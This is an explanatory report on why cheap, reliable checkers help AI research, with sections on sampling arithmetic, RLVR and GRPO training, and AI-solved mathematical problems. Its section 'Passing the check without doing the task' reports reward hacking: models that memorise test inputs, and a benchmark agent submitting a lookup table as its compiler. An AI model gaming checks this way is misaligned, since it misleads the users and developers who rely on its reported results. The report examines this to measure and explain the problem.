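# Can AI speed up research in mathematics and biology? Checkable and open-ended tasks compared

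## What do "verifiable", "open-ended" and "faster research" mean?

AI systems built on language models now do parts of scientific research, from searching the literature to writing proofs and proposing experiments. Their best-known results are in mathematics. In November 2026, L. Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that work with the company's model Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes the proof as reportedly about 17 million lines that a computer can check, plus a short explanatory note.

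The record in biology is more mixed. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, still call the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "often anecdotal". They point to a likely reason, which is that each biomedical test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question, whereas checking a candidate solution in mathematics costs almost nothing and is often immediate.

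That explanation is attractive, and people extend it to coding, business and science in general. Testing it requires care with words that most discussions use loosely.

### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. Liu defines it mathematically as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the program draws one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, then reward it for the outputs they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human preferences from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which suits tasks such as mathematics and code, where an automatic checker can accept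 or reject the answer.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. It uses more computing power per question and does better on hard ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering "coffee beans".

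Liu defines an agent as "model + harness", where the harness is all the software around the model. When the model's output requests a tool, such as a literature search, the harness runs the search and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents more narrowly, requiring that they also plan and act with little or no human oversight. Liu's definition is enough for most purposes, and it includes any language model that uses tools in a loop, with or without human oversight.

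### What Lean checks and what a wet lab checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in a language a computer can check is called formalisation. A beginner might formalise the statement that 2 + 2 does not equal 5, which Lean can settle by computing. The mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to formalise a difficult theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's, and a team led by Johan Commelin did so in Lean.

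*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean's kernel checks only the first. If someone means to prove that there are infinitely many primes but mistakenly writes a statement about whole numbers, the kernel can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A person still has to read the statement to check that it is the intended one.

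A wet lab is a laboratory where people or robots work on cells, molecules or organisms rather than analysing data on a computer. Its experiments check a claim by changing something and observing the effect. For example, to test whether a certain gene helps tumour cells survive, a biologist disables it in one dish of cells, leaves a second dish alone, and counts the survivors in both after some days. She then repeats the experiment with fresh cells. If fewer cells survive without the gene, the result supports her hypothesis but does not prove it, because the procedure may have damaged something else, and cells in a dish behave differently from a tumour in a patient. Finding no difference is also inconclusive, because the gene may not have been properly disabled.

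King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, draws the same contrast between claims based on proof and those based on physical experiment. He adds that nature, though noisy, is not deliberately deceptive. Still, a laboratory result only makes a hypothesis more or less likely, while the Lean kernel either accepts or rejects a proof.

### The scale from verifiable to open-ended

In this report, a checker is whatever decides whether an answer is right, such as a proof-checking program, a test suite, an experiment or a human judge. A task is verifiable if a checker can judge answers quickly, cheaply and with little error. The AI researcher Jason Wei splits this into a longer list of properties. A task is open-ended if there is no agreed test of success, or if the outcome is known only late or depends on somebody's judgement. These are the ends of a scale, and most real work falls between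 them.

Whether a task is verifiable or open-ended doesn't depend on how difficult it is. The Riemann hypothesis has been unsolved for more than 150 years, but it is verifiable in principle.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a set of rules for writing test problems, sets a strict standard for verifiable tasks. The checker must be a program that almost never misses an error or rejects a correct answer, which excludes requests like "make this game more fun". The paper's rule of thumb is that a task is well specified if two experts could each write a checker from its description, and any answer that passed one checker would pass the other.

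*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by what is needed to determine the right answer. In a fully verifiable task, the question X completely determines the answer Y, which information theory writes as H(Y|X) = 0. In an "ideally verifiable" task, the answer becomes definite only after someone supplies missing context. In the remaining tasks, the answer stays indefinite even with that context. Some ideally verifiable tasks look open-ended only because nobody wrote the context down.

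Four tasks show how the scale works.

A proof in Lean is at the verifiable end of the spectrum. Lean's kernel gives the same result no matter who runs it, and that result applies to every case the statement covers. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which classifies methods for checking language models' reasoning, argues that such complete coverage is possible only for properties that can be specified formally. Fact-checking, medical diagnosis and legal analysis can't be checked this completely because they depend on the open world.

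A program with tests is also fairly verifiable, though less so than programmers tend to think. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones, which is quick and easy but leaves all other inputs unchecked. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how often code that passes its tests is still wrong, using 500 real bug reports from open-source software. For each report, they built a formal specification, a mathematically exact account of what the repaired code must do. For example, one plotting library was cutting off part of a histogram, and the specification required the box around the plot to contain every point and to touch the outermost point on each side. About a quarter of the repairs by the model Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input.

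A proof would have caught them, but a proof needs a specification, and somebody has to write it. Only 56% of the specifications the model wrote passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour. When given a correct specification, the model resolved 95% of the issues, up from 85%. Specifying exactly what the code should do is therefore a separate task, and it is less verifiable than the coding.

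The analysis of gene activity data belongs near the middle. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in each of thousands of individual cells, and an analyst then looks for genes whose activity differs between patients and healthy people. The code runs and produces a list of genes, but there is no answer key to check the list against. There are also many ways to produce it. *Beyond benchmarking and towards predictive models of dataset-specific single-cell RNA-seq pipeline performance* gives a simplified example with three steps, four methods per step and two settings per method, which already allows (4 × 2)³ = 512 possible analyses. In practice, the number of sensible analyses is probably in the high thousands, if not millions.

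The choice of method can greatly change the result. *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq* reanalyzes the first such dataset on Alzheimer's disease, from 48 people. A method that treats every cell as an independent observation flags 14,274 genes, while one that first pools each person's cells, because cells from the same brain resemble each other, flags 26.

Part of this disagreement can be checked by shuffling the "patient" and "healthy" labels at random, after which a sound method should find almost nothing. The cell-by-cell method still found large numbers of genes in 100 such shuffles, so it fails. But analysts can't use this check to tell which list is right. When the same team applied the pooling method to a more strictly cleaned version of the data, they got 16 genes, only three of which are also on the list of 26.

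The better test is fresh data from other patients. *Improving Reproducibility of Differentially Expressed Genes in Single-Cell Transcriptomic Studies* (Nakatsuka, Adler and colleagues, 2025) found that genes flagged in a single Alzheimer's or schizophrenia dataset poorly predicted who was a patient in other datasets, while those from Parkinson's, Huntington's and COVID-19 datasets did moderately well. Fresh data can therefore check a finding, but it requires another study.

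Advising a company on entering a new market is among the more open-ended tasks. Biggadike (1979), in *The Risky Business of Diversification*, followed 68 new ventures by large American companies and found that they lost heavily for the first four years and took about eight, on average, to become profitable. A grade given to the original advice after three years would have reflected mostly noise, and even after eight years nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had stayed out.

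*From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) proposes issuing a forecast that can be graded against later events, instead of checking such advice when it is given. In a trial on 21 past start-ups, six of them successes, the forecasting score ranked a random success above a random failure about three times in four. The 95% confidence interval ran from 47% to 98%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Market entry is also a messy task, meaning one with unclear goals, missing context, other people involved or irreversible steps. Tasks are often both messy and open-ended, but the two properties are separate. For example, a delicate price negotiation is messy but not open-ended, because it ends in a number.

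### The stages of research

Mathematics and biology both have some parts that are verifiable and some that are not. Liu divides mathematical research into a loop of six stages, and each stage has a rough counterpart in biology.

| Stage | In mathematics | In biology |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Noticing a pattern and proposing a conjecture | Noticing something unexplained in cells, patients or data and proposing a hypothesis |
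| Problem solving | Proving or disproving the conjecture | Working out what the hypothesis predicts, designing an experiment and running it in the wet lab |
| Verification | Checking the proof, by eye or in Lean | Repeating the experiment, ruling out other explanations, trying other cells, animals or patients |
| Understanding | Seeing why the proof works and which idea is new | Finding the mechanism and revising the hypothesis |
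| Communication | Papers, talks, teaching | The same, plus data and laboratory protocols |
| Application | Use in other problems and other subjects | Diagnostic tests, drugs and the clinical trials they need |

The biological column follows the cycle that King describes. An early example is Adam, a robot that studied the genes of baker's yeast in the 2000s, long before language models could do such work. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

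Two rows of the table cover the wet lab, and the need for lab work may be the deepest difference between the two sciences. A mathematician can finish a proof at a desk and have a machine check it, but a biologist has no finished answer to check until the experiment has run. The slow step in biology therefore comes before verification.

In both sciences the first stage is open-ended, because no program can certify that a conjecture or hypothesis is worth pursuing. Liu, whose systems are designed for problem solving and verification, insists that a good mathematician is not the same as a good problem solver. An AI is a co-pilot if it handles some of the stages while a person directs the work, and an autonomous scientist if it carries a project from question to conclusion without a person deciding the steps.

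### Three meanings of "faster"

"AI makes research faster" can mean more results per year, a lower cost per result, or less time between asking a question and having an answer that the field accepts. People often switch between these meanings without saying so, but AI can improve one of these measures without improving the others.

An imaginary laboratory confirms ten findings a year at $50,000 each, and takes eighteen months to get from a question to a confirmed answer. If it hires a second team and doubles its equipment, it confirms twenty a year, but each finding costs the same and takes just as long. If an AI agent takes over the data analysis instead, the cost might fall to $45,000 per finding, but the cells grow no faster and the equipment still handles ten projects a year. The laboratory could also pay for priority at a sequencing centre. Answers would then arrive after twelve months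 at $55,000 each, but the laboratory would still confirm ten a year because it would start no more projects than before.

Real cases look similar. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents public datasets and disputed questions, including whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each agent also received a short paragraph stating a prior belief. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, which no human analyst can match. But agents primed to believe in the effect of gut bacteria reported larger effects than agents primed to doubt it, from the same data. Across all the questions, 86% of the analyses passed an AI review for major methodological errors, so the review could not show which results were right, and the question about gut bacteria remained open.

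In mathematics, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 722 manuscripts by an internal model at once in October 2026. Counted by results per year, this was an extraordinary month. But about half of the manuscripts were unverified on release, as Liu notes. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen more. The time to an accepted answer was not yet known for the unverified half, because those results still had to be checked.

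## Why does a cheap, reliable check help an AI system so much?

Developers can use a checker's results as the reward when training a model, and users can run the checker on many attempts at one problem and keep those that pass. Either way, a model that is usually wrong can end up giving correct answers.

### Filtering many attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

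1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct (p = 1%) and the model generates 300 independent answers (N = 300), the chance that all of them are wrong is (0.99)^300, or about 5%. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore about 95%.

Somebody still has to find a correct answer, since on average only three of the 300 answers are correct and they may look just like the rest. The usual substitute for a checker is a vote, which returns the most common answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 mathematics problems. A single attempt was correct about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 was correct on 88% of the problems, so a perfect checker would have found a correct answer to all of those. The vote was correct on only 45%, and it hardly improved after about 64 attempts. If the model's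 most common answer to a problem is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

The checker also has to be cheap, because 300 attempts at a single answer need up to 300 checks. Those 300 checks would cost $3 at one cent each, but $600,000 if each were a $2,000 experiment.

### What false acceptances do

Now suppose the checker passes every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, so its false acceptance rate f is 5%. Of the 300 answers, the three correct ones pass, and so do about 15 of the 297 wrong ones. Only about 17% of the accepted answers are correct. In general, the share is

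p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If f is 0.1% instead, the share rises to about 91%. But it also depends on p, so harder problems need a more reliable checker:

| Chance of success per attempt | Accepted answers that are correct, f = 5% | Accepted answers that are correct, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9% |

N doesn't appear in this formula because more attempts increase correct answers and false acceptances in the same proportion. More computing therefore can't make up for a checker that accepts wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this on short programming problems. They used a benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were really correct. Weaker models had more false acceptances, and some couldn't match a single attempt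 by the stronger GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

They then added a penalty for wrong code that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, because problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a pass on a hard problem is more likely to be false. With a weak model and a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The models tested are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

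Rejecting correct answers does much less damage than accepting wrong ones. If a checker never passes a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones, the user needs about 600 attempts instead of 300 for the same 95% chance of getting a correct answer. This is why a proof checker is so valuable for filtering.

A second check helps more if it works differently from the first. If the two checks made independent mistakes, a 5% false acceptance rate would fall to 0.25%, and about 80% of accepted answers would be correct. But a test suite run twice makes the same mistakes both times, and a language model judge is not much better. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had such judges rate each answer ten times, and the ten ratings were worth only one to two independent ones.

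### When attempts are not independent

The 95% figure holds only if p is 1% on this problem. A model that averages 1% across many problems can do far worse. For example, it might solve half of them 2% of the time and the other half never. With 300 attempts at each, it would find a correct answer to nearly all of the first half and none of the second, for a total of about 50%.

Bay and Yearick prove that putting the average p into the formula always gives an upper limit. They also show that if success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1, the failures shrink only as a power of N. If that power is one half, halving the failures takes four times as many attempts, and cutting them to a quarter takes sixteen times as many.

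Attempts at the same problem can also resemble each other, for instance if the software adds little randomness when generating text. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that N attempts count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between one attempt's success and another's. At ρ = 0.1, the 300 attempts count as about ten, and the chance of a correct answer drops from 95% to about 9%.

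This is probably too pessimistic. The formula is exact for estimating a success rate, as Bay and Yearick point out, but not for the chance of finding at least one success. When they compared separate runs of one model on the same problems, the correlation was also close to zero, about 0.0007. The bigger obstacle is that the model can't solve some problems at all, and filtering doesn't help with those.

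### Using the check as a reward

Filtering leaves the model as it was, whereas training changes it. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR for training in which an automatic checker replaces the reward model, a model that scores answers by predicting what people would prefer. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, write the objective as

J(θ) = E_{x∼D} E_{y∼π_θ(·|x)} [r(x, y)].

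Here x is a problem from the training set D, and y is an answer written by the model π_θ, whose adjustable numbers are θ. The reward r(x, y) is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. J is therefore the average share of attempts that pass. Training adjusts θ to increase J, and nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems.

A common way to make the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt i receives an "advantage":

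A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight attempts in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Each correct attempt counts three times as much as each wrong one because correct attempts are a third as common.

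If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens even if some attempts came much closer than others, because they all get the same reward. The model also learns nothing when all eight attempts are correct, because the rewards are again equal.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability that a group of G attempts is unanimous, meaning that all succeed or all fail, as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate. For p = 1% and G = 8, it is 92%. So a problem with a 1% success rate, which filtering would probably solve in 300 attempts, usually contributes nothing to a training step. They also calculated from one model's measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

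*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models performed worse at points in training where more problems had no correct attempt (r = −0.86). But that is only a correlation, and weaker models naturally fail on more problems.

Researchers have tried several ways around this. Agrawal and colleagues gave the model the opening of a known solution as a hint. Success on a set of hard problems rose from 9% to 79% as the prompt included more of the solution. Their method then corrects the training update because the model won't have the hint later, and it beat ordinary GRPO by 3.9 percentage points on average. The method needs a known solution or at least a good hint, which an open problem usually lacks.

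In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for information in a model's failed attempts. Hard problems often stayed unsolved for many training steps and then suddenly became solvable. Before that happened, the model's wrong attempts at these problems tended to show more uncertainty near the beginning than its attempts at problems that stayed unsolved. Varying the penalty for failures based on this uncertainty raised the share of 2024 competition problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 10 percentage points.

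The simplest remedy is to choose problems of the right difficulty, which is easy if a program can generate them. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, games and other subjects, each with its own checker and a setting for difficulty. In one experiment, a model had to spell words backwards. It learned faster when it started with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones as it improved.

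Training also tolerates some errors that would ruin filtering. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI system improves as long as the checker accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. If the shares are equal, learning stalls, and if the checker accepts a larger share of wrong answers, the system gets worse. The researchers saw the same pattern when they added artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python.

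A checker that passes all correct answers and 5% of wrong ones is easily good enough by this standard. False acceptances matter less in training, which averages over thousands of verdicts, than in filtering, where each one gives someone a wrong answer. But the checker is good enough for training only if its errors don't change as the model learns.

### Wei's "verifier's law"

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) makes a general claim about the value of checking. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take as much work to check as to do. Still others are harder to check, since someone can claim in seconds that a new diet is healthy, but testing the claim takes years.

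Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By "easy to verify" he means five properties:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
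5. The check can rank solutions, rather than just pass or fail them.

People can sometimes create these properties with work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests.

He also points out that developers can train a model on the unsolved problem they want it to solve. They normally test a model on problems it hasn't trained on, to learn whether its skill generalises, but generalisation doesn't matter if the aim is to solve one valuable open problem.

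In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on each problem in 50 rounds of 512 attempts, for about $500 per problem. One problem, posed by Paul Erdős, was to divide a set of whole numbers into two halves so that the differences between them are spread as evenly as possible. Any valid construction proves an upper bound on a certain constant, and smaller bounds are better. The method reduced the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also produced a program for a graphics chip that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

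The fifth property was essential here. Because the reward depended on the size of the bound, the model could learn from small improvements long before it reached the record. If the reward had been 1 for beating the record and 0 otherwise, the early rounds would probably have earned only zeros, and the model would have learned nothing.

Speed matters because each round has to finish before the next can start. If a check took a week, 50 rounds would take almost a year, even with all 512 checks in each round running at once. That is a serious problem for anything that needs a wet lab. Running checks in parallel also matters. If a check took ten seconds but only one could run at a time, the 25,600 checks would take about three days.

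Training the model on the problem may not be the best use of the checker. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) left the model unchanged and gave it a growing file of lessons from earlier attempts. This method scored better than training in every comparison on five mathematical tasks, and in one set of runs it also used over 80% less computation. Both methods depend on checking a large number of attempts.

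### Is the law a finding?

Verifier's law is a rule of thumb. Nobody has measured verifiability on a scale that would give "proportional" a precise meaning, and Wei supports the law mainly by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves too few hard-to-verify benchmarks to tell whether AI does worse on them.

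Mathematics and programming are easy to check, but they also have enormous amounts of written material and need no physical equipment. Any of these could account for some of AI's progress in these fields.

The second half of the law is difficult to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". If AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender can say that the task was impossible or that AI needs more time. But Wei also predicts that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties. If AI failed to solve such a problem after years of serious effort, and people knew the problem was solvable, that would count against his prediction.

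Easy checking isn't enough if the system has no practical way to find a correct answer. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors in an instant, but a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about how to improve it, and random guessing would almost never succeed. The check doesn't help here until somebody has a much better method than guessing.

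Evidence against the law could also come from training that works just as well without a reliable check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 competition problems in two ways, one using a checker with the correct answers and the other using a reward model without access to them. On a standard set of 500 problems, the score rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with the checker and to 78.8% with the reward model. On a harder set of olympiad problems, it rose from 38.7% to 41.3% with the checker and barely changed with the reward model.

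So a model can learn a good deal of mathematics without an answer key, which the simplest reading of the law wouldn't predict. The researchers suggest that the reward model may have learned from human preferences to recognize correct answers to some degree. If so, it was acting as a noisy checker, and the result fits the law better than it first seems to. A stronger test would train models on many kinds of task while changing only the quality of the check. The law doesn't predict whether skills from checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones.

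### Passing the check without doing the task

Training rewards whatever the checker accepts. For example, a model might have to write a sorting program, which the checker tries on five lists. Six of the model's eight attempts are real sorting programs with a small bug. The other two recognise the five lists and print the right output for each. These two fakes pass and get an advantage of +1.73, while the six real attempts get −0.58, so training makes fakes more likely. If this continues until all eight attempts are fakes, every reward is 1, every advantage is 0, and learning stops.

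Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without any intention to cheat, as long as a wrong answer passes the check and is easier to find than a correct one. Reward hacking also limits the reassuring result about noisy checkers. The false acceptance rate may start at 5%, but it rises as the model produces more of the wrong answers that pass. In the sorting example it reaches 100%, so the checker no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

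*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features in ways the written requirements already called for. In a database, for example, the visible tests tried each type of command separately, while the hidden tests used several in one query.

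The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones. For tasks under 10,000 lines of code, the gap between the two pass rates was at most 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. One agent submitted a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs as its compiler. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but more search didn't reliably close them, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

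Some of that gap comes from ordinary bugs rather than reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones doesn't prove gaming, because a genuine attempt can also have bugs that the visible tests miss. The memorised table is a clear case of reward hacking, but a database whose features work separately and fail together could be the result of either. The distinction hardly matters to the user, since the visible score overstates how well the program works in both cases.

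Developers can keep some tests hidden to measure how much a model exploits gaps in the checker. But if they use the hidden results as a reward, or keep choosing the version that scores best on them, those tests become part of the checker and the model can start to exploit their gaps too. Developers then need new tests, and somebody has to work out what the old ones missed.

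## Which open mathematical problems have AI systems solved, and how often do they succeed?

Many of the open problems that AI systems have solved were posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often offering money for the answer. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to track them, and by the summer of 2026 it listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Erdős's problems suit AI systems because most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done best, and because they vary so much in difficulty that even a weak system could probably solve a few.

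A problem that the website lists as open may still have a published solution. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician looked for a solution and didn't find one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found papers that already contained the solutions. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists ten such problems under literature search. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Weil deleted his post. Finding the papers wasn't new mathematics, but it was useful because mathematicians had wasted time on questions that were already answered.

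### From problem 728 to the unit-distance problem

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price made a similar mistake that Christmas. They announced that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333, but a few hours later another user of the website pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

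Problem 728 concerns when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. For example, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 works, because 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440. The gap a + b − n is 2 in this case, and Erdős and his co-authors wanted to know how large it can get. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives the result that the AI systems proved. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, infinitely many solutions have a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n, even if a and b must stay well below n.

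The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The question then becomes whether the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) is the number of carries when adding m to itself in base p. In the example, m = 3 is 11 in binary, and adding 11 to 11 takes two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 exactly twice. A counting argument shows that some m produces enough carries for every relevant prime at once.

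The strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance, who soon extended his own methods to get similar results. Barreto and Price chose the problem and prompted the model. They had learned that it did better if they made the problem sound easier than it was. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned the argument into a Lean proof. Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI, but Liu describes it as minor.

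The unit-distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is far more famous. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly 1 apart among n points in the plane. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, because log log n grows without limit. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so the exponent for the largest possible count also approaches 1.

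In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. OpenAI (2026) reports that for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton showed that 0.014 works. The improvement is tiny, since n^0.014 only reaches 2 when n is about 3 × 10²¹, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed positive δ.

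Erdős's grid is related to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and therefore more unit distances. Number theorists knew these systems well, but nobody had successfully used them on this problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, "without any hesitation".

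People contributed little to the proof itself. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. Outside mathematicians then checked, simplified and explained the proof. Bloom and three others later used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

### The Jacobian counterexample: hard to find, easy to check

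In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5.

The conjecture is about maps that send each point to another point using polynomials. In two dimensions, one such map is

F(x, y) = (x + y², y).

Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches area near each point. Combining the four partial derivatives gives 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 at every point. The map also has a polynomial inverse, (u, v) ↦ (u − v², v). The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse, and therefore never sends two different points to the same place.

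Alpöge's map acts on three complex numbers, uses polynomials of degree up to 7, and has a constant determinant. But it sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Checking this is routine and involves taking nine partial derivatives, expanding one determinant to confirm that every term except the constant cancels, and substituting two points to confirm that they give the same result. Within a day, other researchers had verified the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof-checking system similar to Lean.

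Finding the map is harder. A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables can have 120 coefficients, so three of them can have 360. Their determinant can have up to 1,330 terms, and all but one must vanish, which gives as many as 1,329 equations in 360 unknowns. The map must also send two different points to the same point. Guessing coefficients at random would practically never work.

This one example also settles every higher dimension, because the map can leave any extra coordinates unchanged. It doesn't settle the two-dimensional case, which Liu notes is the one experts mostly care about. It is also unclear how much Alpöge steered the model. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such projects usually involve skilled mathematicians and that nobody has published the prompts behind them.

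In August, Alpöge and two colleagues used Claude to find Hadamard matrices of all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which one was expected to exist but none had been found. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The smallest of the twelve sizes was 668, and a computer can check a proposed table of that size by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows.

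### From August to December

Most open problems require a proof that something holds in every case rather than an object like this, and there may be no quick calculation that confirms the proof.

On 1 August OpenAI released results on ten open problems, produced by an internal version of its next model, Astra. One result resolved Erdős problem 183. Suppose every pair among N points is joined by a line in one of r colours. If N is large enough, three of the points must form a triangle of a single colour. With two colours, the smallest such N is six. The model proved that this minimum grows faster than c^r for any fixed c. It also answered a central question by proving that there is a "non-sofic" group, meaning a system of symmetries that finite rearrangements can't approximate.

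According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, people and the model wrote the manuscripts together, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Bloom called the results "big news" and ranked them above the unit-distance disproof, though some specialists have questioned where a few of the key ideas came from.

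In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. The best known methods were faster but still took cⁿ steps for some c above 1, and the hypothesis was that every method must have this exponential growth.

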